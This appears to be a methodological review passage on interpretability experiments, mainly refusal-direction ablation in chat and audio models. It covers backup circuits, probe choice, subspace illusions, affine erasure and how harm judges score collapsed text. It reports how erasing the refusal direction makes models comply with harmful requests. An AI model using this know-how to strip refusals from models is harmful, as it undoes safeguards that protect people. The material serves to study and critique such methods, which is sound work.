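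GPT-2 small has heads that behave like this. On the task with John and Mary, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads that help detect the repeated name had a pure indirect effect close to zero and contributed almost entirely through the interaction. A researcher looking only for components that can start the behaviour would miss them. One head that copies the name into the answer showed the opposite pattern. Its pure effect was the largest of all, at 2.575, but its natural effect was only 0.294, because most of its contribution was dispensable when the rest of the network was working normally. (These effects are changes in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names.)

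To detect a backup feature, a researcher has to erase it together with the main one. In the toy circuit, erasing either f or g alone has no effect, but erasing both stops the behaviour. The researcher needs the results of the single erasures as well as the joint one, because erasing both would also stop the behaviour if g were the only cause.

Joint erasure requires knowing what g is, and the patching pattern doesn't show this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied four heads whose scores suggested that they duplicated the main name-copying heads. Erasing the main heads made almost no difference to the effect of three of the four, so redundancy with the main heads was not what reduced the importance of those three in the intact network. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because even 20 candidate components have more than a million subsets.

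Erasing more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task with outputs from the comparison prompt, and the score gap shrank by 4.75. When they did this to all 144 heads, it shrank by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads shrank the gap by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but widened it by 1.08 when the 26 had already been replaced. The effect of the 118 heads therefore depends on whether the 26 are intact, so they have no single importance that an erasure could measure.

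### Why erasure and addition together are not enough

Arditi and colleagues base their claim that the refusal direction is "both necessary and sufficient" on erasing the direction and adding it. Passing both tests is much better evidence than passing one. It rules out a gate that requires both the direction and another condition, provided the neutral inputs lack that other condition. But it doesn't prove that the model has a single natural pathway for the behaviour.

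Constant support passes both tests, even though f carries no information. On a neutral input, f is 1 and c is 0, so adding 1 to f raises the sum to 2 and the model acts. But no ordinary input sets f to 2. This is less of a worry for the refusal direction, because adding the difference-in-means vector moves an average harmless activation to the harmful average, which is within the model's normal range. That argument doesn't apply when researchers add large multiples of a direction.

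Ablation tests can also miss a pathway that the test inputs don't activate. Suppose the model acts if max(f, h) > 0.5, and h is active only when there is a system prompt. Without a system prompt, erasing f stops the behaviour and adding f starts it, just as if f were the sole cause. With one, h produces the behaviour even after f is erased. Llama-2's system prompt could have protected the edited model through a pathway like this, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

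Several coordinates can also pass both tests if they form a chain. If f sets a second coordinate k, and k triggers the behaviour, a researcher can stop or start the behaviour at either point. Finding one such coordinate therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is determined there. A successful intervention may also work through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Khemais cites earlier work in which patching along a direction changed a model's behaviour through a direction that the unedited model didn't use.

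### Objections to counterfactual tests

Counterfactual tests miss some causes. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit it together, and either alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have shattered if one rock had been missing, so neither counts as a cause on the simple counterfactual test. This is called overdetermination, and the backup circuit has the same structure. Mueller explains that it could arise in a network if two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Either neuron can bring the third close to its maximum, so removing one has little effect.

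In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller counts known cases of self-repair in language models as preemption. These cases are easier to find than cases of overdetermination, because erasing the first cause reveals the second.

Counterfactual dependence also isn't transitive. Mueller's example, again from Hall, is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. So if a behaviour depends on a direction, and the direction depends on an earlier feature, a separate test is needed to show that the behaviour depends on that feature. The inference would be safe if all of the earlier feature's influence had to pass through the intermediate step. Mueller suggests that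 the whole residual stream at the end of a layer may be such a bottleneck, but a single direction generally isn't.

Mueller nevertheless defends counterfactual tests. Theories that define causes by regular succession have trouble separating causes from correlations. Theories based on the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as momentum between billiard balls, would need an equivalent quantity in a transformer, and it isn't clear what that would be. Such alternatives were motivated largely by the difficulty of observing counterfactuals in settings like clinical trials, but researchers can observe them in a neural network by setting any activation to any value and running the model again.

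Mueller argues that missing a few causes could matter, because models may encode some kinds of features more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds. Mueller accepts that it helps that effects in a network are continuous, since a partial cause still produces a small measurable change. But Mueller also notes that effects can still level off, and that researchers usually apply a cut-off and discard the small ones.

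Mueller also concedes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that redundant components usually add to each other's effects, which makes each of them detectable. He was unsure how these problems apply to methods that erase directions, since he wrote mainly about neurons and attention heads. Overdetermination weakens the inference from "erasing f changed nothing" to "the model doesn't use f", but it gives no reason to doubt a dependence that an erasure did reveal. Constant support is the more serious problem for successful erasures, and patching can test for it.

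### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists have made the same kind of inference since the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca linked a patient's speech defects to damage in the left frontal cortex. They now also switch brain areas off to test whether they are necessary for a behaviour, and stimulate them to test whether they are sufficient, as *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* warns that redundant and interdependent circuits can make a circuit look only sufficient or only necessary, as happens with the backup and the gate.

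Brains are harder to experiment on than models. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, recalls that early researchers who knocked out a gene and saw some function lost tended to conclude that the gene controlled that function, even though the animal's brain might have developed differently without the gene. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* lists further difficulties, including the plasticity of an injured brain and the problem of inferring function from individual patients. A language model doesn't grow or heal between tests, so a researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without the erasure, and repeat this on thousands of inputs. Later layers can still compensate within a single run, but the erasure almost certainly caused any difference in the output.

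The erasure may not have affected anything specific. If refusals disappear while benchmark scores hold steady, refusal may just be the first behaviour to fail in a slightly damaged model. Erasing random directions roughly doubled harmful compliance in the smallest Qwen3 model, which suggests that this can happen.

Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines this as a case where one lesion impairs function 1 but not function 2, and another lesion does the reverse. The classic example is damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs comprehension.

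*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof, from research on visual perception, that applies directly to erasures. Suppose a single quantity p, such as the general health of the network, determines both a model's refusal rate and its arithmetic score, and that raising p never lowers either. If erasure A leaves the refusal rate lower than erasure B does, p must be lower after A. If A also leaves the arithmetic score higher than B does, p must be higher after A. These can't both be true, so no single quantity of this kind can explain both results.

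The proof holds only if p affects both scores in a consistent direction. If mild damage made a model refuse more and severe damage made it refuse less, one quantity could produce a double dissociation. Erasing language features in Llama 3.1 8B nearly produced a double dissociation. Except for English, each language's features mattered mainly for that language, and general damage explains this pattern poorly.

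The claim that a double dissociation also shows that a system has separate modules is more controversial. *The modular mind and psychiatry* treats selective impairments as evidence for mental modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without separable components. Language models are distributed networks, so the second view is safer here. The Llama result shows that different languages rely on different directions, but the model could still process all the languages with largely the same layers and attention heads.

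## How is the direction chosen, and how does the choice limit the claim?

The residual stream of a large chat model has thousands of dimensions, so researchers can't erase every direction in turn and see what happens, and instead compute a direction from data. Different methods can produce quite different directions from the same data, and some use the model's behaviour to choose the direction before the experiment that is supposed to test how that direction affects behaviour.

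### Four methods

- Difference-in-means, the gap between the two class averages, needs no training and contains everything that differs on average between the classes.
- Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, looks for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. The weights, scaled to length 1, serve as the direction.
- Principal component analysis ignores the labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The researcher then checks whether the classes separate along it.
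- Distributed alignment search trains a direction on the model's output. It patches the coordinate along a trial direction from one input into another, and adjusts the direction until the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) groups such methods by what they require of the intervention. The first three don't use its effect on the output, while the usual training for distributed alignment search rewards a larger effect.

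Principal components depend heavily on what varies in the data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models on simple true and false statements. In the 13B and 70B models, the first two components separated true statements from false ones. But when they took the activations at a statement's last word instead of its full stop, the components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

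### Good classifiers with little effect

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a direction that classifies truth well can change the model's answers about truth. They trained directions on statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to some of the model's activations while it processed a false statement, and subtracted it while it processed a true one. This method shifts activations, which is a form of activation addition, and does not erase anything.

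They scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, the shift turned the average false statement into the average true one. Write D for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. For false statements, the normalised effect is

(D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. If D were −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, an effect of 0.77 would mean the shift raised D from −0.6 to 0.17. The measure for true statements is the same with the roles swapped.

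| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
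| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

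The logistic-regression and mean-difference probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 13B model, however, shifting along the logistic-regression direction found from the city statements had effects of 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the mean-difference direction. The two directions had nearly equal effects in the 70B model, so logistic regression doesn't always find directions with little effect. A researcher could not have predicted either result from the probes' accuracy alone.

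Marks and Tegmark suggest a geometric reason, which an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose truth adds t × (1, 0) to an activation, where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second feature, unrelated to truth, adds f × (0.6, 0.8), and f varies widely. The activation is then (t + 0.6f, 0.8f). The difference between the class averages is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. It is a mediocre classifier because its output, t + 0.6f, can have the wrong sign when f is large. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8t whatever f is, so logistic regression moves towards it. This direction classifies better because it is perpendicular to the second feature, but that also puts it about 37 degrees away from the truth direction.

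Shifting along (0.8, −0.6), scaled as described above, moves the average false statement from (−1, 0) to (0.28, −0.96). The probe gives this point the same score as the average true statement at (1, 0), but a later layer that reads the first entry gets 0.28 instead of 1.

The same geometry affects erasure. Erasing the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.8f), which no longer contains the truth feature, t. Erasing the probe's direction, (0.8, −0.6), leaves (0.36t + 0.6f, 0.48t + 0.8f), which still contains t, mixed with the other feature, f. If erasing a probe's direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, the reason may be that the feature is still present. Erasing the mean difference also removes the 0.6f from the first entry, so a change in behaviour could come from losing that part of f.

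The last two rows of the table show the opposite problem, a large effect from a direction that classifies badly. Marks and Tegmark took text that made no factual claims and ended it with either the word a language model ranked most likely or the word it ranked hundredth. On some sets of statements, probes trained on this text did worse than chance at telling true from false. But in the 13B model, the mean difference had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these statements, so a shift towards "likely" may do much the same as a shift towards "true", and a large effect on one test set doesn't show which feature the direction represents.

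### Confounded contrasts

Truth and probability coincided by accident in the Spanish statements, but the design of refusal experiments makes several differences coincide. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from four collections made for safety research and their harmless ones from Alpaca's everyday tasks. The two groups differ in how dangerous the requests are, but also in topic, in the reply a chat model is expected to give, and probably in style.

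If an activation is roughly a sum of features, each with its own direction, difference-in-means gives the sum of those directions, each weighted by how much its feature's average level differs between the two groups. Testing the resulting direction on new harmful requests doesn't help separate the features, because the new requests have the same topics and call for the same refusals.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the intended feature is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because training favours a wide margin between the classes, and the correlated feature can widen the margin for the examples closest to the boundary. The probe's direction then mixes the two features, so erasing it can also remove some of the correlated feature.

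In their illustration, a classifier predicts people's professions without using gender, and a researcher erases gender to check this. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks profession and the second tracks gender, but the gender probe also partly tracks profession and points along (0.6, 0.8). Two people in the same profession have activations (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). Erasing the probe's direction changes these to (−0.64, 0.48) and (1.28, −0.96). The profession entries now have opposite signs, so the classifier assigns the two people to different professions. The researcher would conclude that the classifier had relied on gender, although the erasure introduced that dependence. A random-direction control would probably not reveal the mistake, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to the profession direction.

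Kumar and colleagues found such false positives in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it, and then removed the concept with the repeated projections of amnesic probing. In one case, the classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". The classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever these words were correlated with contradiction in the probe's training data, but not when they were uncorrelated. Directional ablation removes only one direction, so accuracy is less likely to fall that far. But one projection was enough to produce the false positive in the profession example, and difference-in-means would have produced the same error on data where gender and profession were correlated.

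To avoid this, Kumar and colleagues recommend pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. For refusal, this would mean harmful and harmless requests on the same subject and in similar wording. Topic then averages about the same in both groups and cancels out of the mean difference. Harmfulness is still mixed with the expected reply, because the model refuses the harmful request in each pair and answers the harmless one. To separate those two, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

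The evidence that matching helps is mixed. True statements about cities tend to pair closely associated names, such as Beijing and China, but when the statements are negated ("The city of Beijing is not in China"), the false ones do. When Marks and Tegmark trained on both kinds together, the effects of both methods rose in the 13B model. But when they combined "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements, the effects of the mean difference fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, even though the new probes classified the Spanish statements more accurately. They called this surprising and had no explanation.

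### Selection by outcome

Arditi and colleagues tested many candidate directions and kept the one that did best on validation requests. It had to reduce refusals when erased and cause them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

Choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates how good that result is, and Arditi and colleagues corrected for this by running the main tests on new requests. This makes the measured effect trustworthy, but they still picked the direction because erasing it works. The results show that at least one candidate can switch refusal off and on. They don't show that the model relies on the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests, which may have been a different candidate that failed the validation test. The published success rates would look the same even if only one candidate in a hundred had worked.

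Selection could also favour a direction that stops refusals only because erasing it damages something the model needs in order to refuse. If one arbitrary direction in 50 did this, a researcher who tried 100 of them would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one, and it would pass a test on new requests because the damage would affect those too. A fair control would put as many random directions through the same selection and report the best of them. This explanation fits the result of Arditi and colleagues poorly, because their candidates were not arbitrary and a direction that only causes damage would be unlikely to produce fluent refusals when added. But it's a real concern for studies that select on erasure alone.

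Distributed alignment search selects from every possible direction instead of a fixed list. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared its directions with patching the model's whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. In one small Qwen model judging film reviews, patching a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must have moved the answer the opposite way, by about twice the effect of the whole. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from maximizing the effect to matching the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A very large effect may therefore reflect the training goal more than the model.

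### The subspace illusion

A learned direction can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a tiny network. The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs their sum, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected, because its weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

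The direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the disconnected and dormant values and leaves out the third. For x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching along this direction from an input of 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although the patch didn't change the third value, which normally carries the signal. The patch copied information about the input from the disconnected value into the dormant value, where it could affect the output.

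Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions that encode which name comes first, one inside an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and one in the residual stream. Their main measure is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

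| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |

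Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the MLP's output step discards, and patching the whole MLP did not weaken the model's preference at all. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. (Every part of the residual stream can be read by some later component, so "disconnected" here means the part not read by the three attention heads that copy the name.) Makelov and colleagues found misleading MLP directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions arise from linear algebra rather than from anything the model has learned.

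Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations vary in ways that don't affect later steps, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, which they regard as a fact about the network's geometry. They argue that even the third hidden value in the tiny network, which plainly carries the signal, fails the test. After they removed its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the original effect.

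That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along a unit vector, and rescaling the remaining part to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in the toy case, but it doesn't reject only the faithful direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy distinction is artificial, because rotating the hidden values puts the misleading direction in the faithful one's role. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

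The two sides also disagree about what the GPT-2 figures mean. Wu and colleagues read the 4.2 percent of changed answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP, since GPT-2 gets over 90 percent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues consider it significant that a single component removes nearly half of the preference, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three such shifts would change it. Neither reading supports citing the MLP direction as the place where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues have the stronger case on a second experiment, about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so it may have been fitted only to produce one particular answer.

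### Does the illusion carry over to erasure?

The debate is about patching, but the tiny network behaves the same way under erasure. Erasing the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0 for every x. Erasing the third value also gives 0, but erasing only the first or second value leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who saw only the zero output from the first erasure could wrongly conclude that the network uses that direction to carry x.

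Makelov and colleagues tested an intervention close to erasure in the larger GPT2-XL. Like directional ablation, it subtracted an activation's component along a vector, but the vector could have any length. They built the vectors to imitate a known method for overwriting facts in a model's weights, and the imitation worked well in a range of middle layers. When they removed the disconnected part of each vector, the probability of the new answer hardly rose.

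Directions like the refusal direction are much less prone to this problem. They lie in the residual stream, so signals from earlier components can't bypass the edit at the edited token position. Difference-in-means also can't select a dormant direction, because a coordinate that is the same in both classes adds nothing to the difference between their averages. In the tiny network, the mean difference between large and small inputs points along (1, 0, 1). Erasing this direction removes the real signal, even though the direction includes the disconnected value.

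This protection holds only where the researcher computed the direction. Arditi and colleagues erased theirs throughout the network, and elsewhere the coordinate along that direction may not differ between harmful and harmless requests. If that coordinate is normally well above zero, erasing it could stop a refusal by removing a constant input that refusal depends on. Patching in the coordinate from a harmless request, one layer at a time, would show where it carries information about the request.

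## Could the erasure itself, or the scoring, produce the change?

Even when a direction carries the right feature, erasing it can give a misleading result. Setting the coordinate along that direction to zero may push an activation outside the range the model normally works in, so that the model fails for reasons that have little to do with the feature. The program that grades the replies may also misclassify broken text as the behaviour the researcher is looking for.

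### What zero means

Nothing in a model's training makes a coordinate of zero mean that the feature is absent. Suppose harmful requests average 5 along a direction and harmless ones average 1. Erasure sets both to 0, which moves the typical harmful request past the harmless average and shifts the typical harmless request too. If the requests in each class stay close to their average, no ordinary request has a coordinate as low as 0.

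In this case the overshoot is small. If the averages were 25 and 21, the gap between the classes would still be 4, but erasure would shift every activation by 20 or more. That could change the output drastically for reasons that have almost nothing to do with harmfulness.

The position of zero is also arbitrary. A copy of a network could add 20 to the coordinate at one step and subtract 20 at the next, and it would give the same answer as the original to every input. But if a researcher erases the coordinate between the two steps, the rest of the copy receives −20, while the rest of the original receives 0. Two networks that behave identically can therefore react differently to the same erasure.

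Mean replacement avoids this problem. It removes the activation's own coordinate and inserts the average coordinate of some reference set of inputs:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀμ)

Here μ is the average activation of the reference set. If the reference set is the harmless requests, the edit sets every activation's coordinate to 1 in the first example. The same edit works in the altered copy, where the harmless average is 21 and the next step turns it back into 1. The choice of reference set matters, because averaging over equal numbers of both classes would give 3, which is not a typical value for either class.

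Setting the coordinate to zero and replacing it with its average over harmless requests erase the same information. After either edit, the coordinate is the same for every input, so later layers can't use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The edited activations differ only by a constant shift. If zeroing stops a behaviour and inserting the average does not, the lost information can't be the reason, and the behaviour probably depends on a constant contribution from the coordinate.

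Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, turn this point into a claim about how models represent refusal. A linear function has no constant term, so it gives zero at the origin of activation space. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its zero can lie anywhere. They argue that researchers had assumed the linear version without justification, since typical activations often lie far from the origin and the typical level of most behaviours is not "none". Write μ₀ for the harmless average and r for the difference-in-means vector. The degree of refusal in an activation is then

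a = r·(x − μ₀) / (r·r)

The degree of refusal is 0 for the average harmless request and 1 for the average harmful one. If the average coordinate is 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, the degree of refusal is (coordinate − 1)/4. Erasure sets the coordinate to 0, which gives −0.25. If the averages are 25 and 21, erasure gives −5.25. This is below the harmless average by more than five times the gap between the classes, and there is no reason to expect sensible text from such an activation.

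Marshall and colleagues tested ten open models and saw the problem most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention as a transformer does. After directional ablation, the model produced stray digits and word fragments. When they inserted the harmless average instead, it wrote coherent text. Both methods removed the same information, so the nonsense must have come from setting the value to zero. They inspected the activations and found that plain erasure was a far stronger intervention in this network than in Llama 2.

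Erasure hardly worsened Llama-3 8B's predictions of its own normal replies, so zero was probably much closer to the harmless average in the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested.

In Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues used the affine edit to set the coordinate to the same value for harmful and harmless requests, but the model was still somewhat more likely to refuse the harmful ones. If refusal depended only on this coordinate, the two rates would have been equal. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be slightly wrong, or that projection may not fully erase the concept. In preliminary experiments, more thorough linear erasers didn't close the gap and often made matters worse.

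### Erasing a direction just before the output

After the last layer, a transformer only rescales the activation and converts it into token scores, so researchers can calculate exactly what an erasure at that point does. Dang and Ngo (2026) used this in *Centered Ablation* to work out why erasure does almost nothing in some models and wrecks the text in others.

Leave the rescaling aside, since it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number and doesn't change their order. Each token v has a vector w, and its score is w·x. After the erasure, the score is

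w·x − (r̂ᵀx)(w·r̂)

The term w·r̂ is a fixed number for each token, so erasure applies a fixed list of adjustments to the vocabulary, scaled by the coordinate of the current activation. The direction determines which tokens gain or lose.

For example, suppose "Sorry" scores 10 and "Here" scores 8 at the start of a reply to a harmful request, and their values of w·r̂ are 0.5 and −0.1. If the coordinate is 5, erasure changes the scores to 7.5 and 8.5, and the reply opens with "Here". On a harmless request with a coordinate of 1, erasure lowers the score of "Sorry" by only 0.5. But if harmless requests had a coordinate of 21, "Sorry" would lose 10.5 points at every step of every reply, and the scores of thousands of other tokens would rise or fall by 21 times the size of their own w·r̂. The model would repeatedly choose the tokens with the largest gains, whatever the text was about.

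Dang and Ngo found that real activations at this point resemble the second case, in that they lie far from the origin and share a large common part. In the three models where they measured this, the average harmless activation had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average of all activations (a cosine of 1 means the same direction). If a refusal direction overlaps with the common part, activations will have a large coordinate along it even on harmless text, such as text about cooking.

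Dang and Ngo tested eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The calculation correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's reply for 96.1 percent of prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, plain erasure made the text collapse into repetition on half of the prompts. Repetitive text compresses well, so they counted a reply as collapsed if it was at least 200 bytes long and a compression program shrank it to under a fifth of its length.

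They also compared the spread of the adjustments with the spread of the model's own scores. For Gemma-2-9B under plain erasure, the adjustments varied slightly more than the scores, with an average ratio of 1.03. In every other combination of model, direction and calibration sample, the ratio was at most 0.90, and on average 0.6 percent of replies collapsed. This is what we would expect from the calculation, but the threshold is not well established because only one model crosses it.

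In Llama-3.2-3B, the position of zero hid an effect instead. The average harmless activation had a cosine of −0.28 with the refusal direction, and the average harmful one had a cosine of 0.32. Zero was about midway between the two averages, so erasure moved harmful requests only about halfway to the harmless average. After the erasure, 86 percent of replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. When Dang and Ngo corrected for the common part of the activations, this fell to 19 percent. A researcher who saw only the 86 percent figure could easily have concluded that refusal in this model has little to do with the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

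Inserting the harmless average also has drawbacks. Dang and Ngo tried it after the last layer, which is not where Marshall and colleagues had used it, and it caused the only clear loss of quality in their experiments. When another model compared the edited Gemma-2-9B's answers to ordinary questions with the original's, it rated 28 percent of them worse and 4.5 percent better. Inserting the average still removes all variation along the direction, including variation unrelated to refusal.

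These results apply only to erasure after the last layer. When a feature is erased earlier, the remaining layers process the edited activation, so the effect can't be calculated as simply.

### Judges and broken text

Collapsed text is a problem for automatic scoring, and the usual judges label it differently. Dang and Ngo compared two judges on 240 replies from Gemma-2-9B after plain erasure, 120 collapsed and 120 fluent. HarmBench's classifier labelled 1.7 percent of the collapsed replies harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a newer version of Meta's detector, labelled 98.3 percent of them harmful. The two judges gave largely the same labels to the fluent replies.

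This disagreement was enough to create a large false result. Llama Guard rated Gemma-2-9B's replies harmful on 64.8 percent of requests after plain erasure, compared with 18.4 percent after the corrected version, and the difference was statistically significant in all six repetitions of the experiment. When Dang and Ngo counted only fluent replies as harmful, the figures were 15.8 and 17.3 percent, with no significant difference. Repetitive nonsense had accounted for about 49 of the 64.8 points. HarmBench's classifier would have caused the opposite error, making a broken model look safe.

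Phrase matching also fails on such text. A reply that repeats one word hundreds of times contains no stock apology, so the refusal score used by Arditi and colleagues counts it as compliance. Their second measure, Llama Guard 2, may well have flagged nonsense, as its successor tends to. A model whose output had collapsed could therefore have scored as a success on both of their main measures.

But it almost certainly doesn't explain their result. The edited models kept nearly all of their benchmark scores, and HarmBench's classifier, which tends not to label incoherent text as harmful, also labelled most completions harmful when there was no system prompt. The risk is greater in studies that report only one judge's scores and omit the rate of incoherent replies.

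### First words and whole replies

Measuring the log-odds of a refusal in the first word requires no judge, but the first word doesn't always show whether the reply complies. After the corrected erasure, Gemma-2-9B no longer opened with a refusal, but 116 of 240 replies still deflected the request in fluent prose.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found the same gap between opening and reply. An audio language model attaches a speech encoder to a text model that has usually already had safety training. Foo and Lee played spoken harmful and harmless requests to these models, computed a difference-in-means direction, and erased it at a single layer of the text model. They measured the difference between the log of the total probability of typical refusal openings and that of typical compliant ones, which is positive when refusal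 is more likely.

The table shows four of their models. The last column is the share of normally refused requests that got a harmful answer after the erasure, according to HarmBench's classifier.

| Model | Normal margin | Change in margin after erasure | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49 |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10 |
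| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0 |

The margin fell by a similar amount in all four models, but the written answers ranged from mostly harmful to never harmful. Ultravox had the largest fall and one of the smallest changes in behaviour. The models' different starting margins may explain much of this. If Ultravox's margin starts at 13.12 and falls by 7.69, it would still strongly favour refusal, while Qwen2.5-Omni's would end near zero. But the normal margins and the changes come from separate runs, so subtracting one from the other gives only a guess about individual requests. Foo and Lee checked the margin against judgments of the full text in Qwen2.5-Omni. The margin's sign matched the judgment in 97 percent of cases when the margin was larger than 3 in either direction, but in only 70 percent of the replies after erasure.

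A large change in log-odds shows that the first word depends on the direction, but we need a separate measurement to tell how far the reply depends on it.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

A stable benchmark score is the usual evidence that an erasure was clean, but it can miss large changes in a model's answers. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, MMLU moved by at most 0.7 points in every model, whichever version of the direction they used. Yet plain erasure rewrote up to 88 percent of Gemma-2-2B's answers to ordinary requests. An answer counted as rewritten if its text was less than half similar to the original.

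A multiple-choice answer depends only on which of four letters scores highest, so it can stay the same when a change to the model alters most of a paragraph. A model that compared the rewritten answers with the originals rated most of them no worse. The MMLU scores were therefore an accurate sign that the models had kept their abilities. But the claim that an erasure changed refusal and nothing else also covers ordinary replies, and multiple-choice answers are poor evidence about those.

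The type of behaviour also matters. A reply's opening words can often settle whether it is a refusal, but its emotional tone depends on word choice throughout. Dang and Ngo repeated their experiment with directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear. The directions seemed to capture the intended emotions, since the tokens most affected by the happiness direction included "joyful" and "delighted". But erasing the directions changed the judged emotion by only 2.9 points on average.

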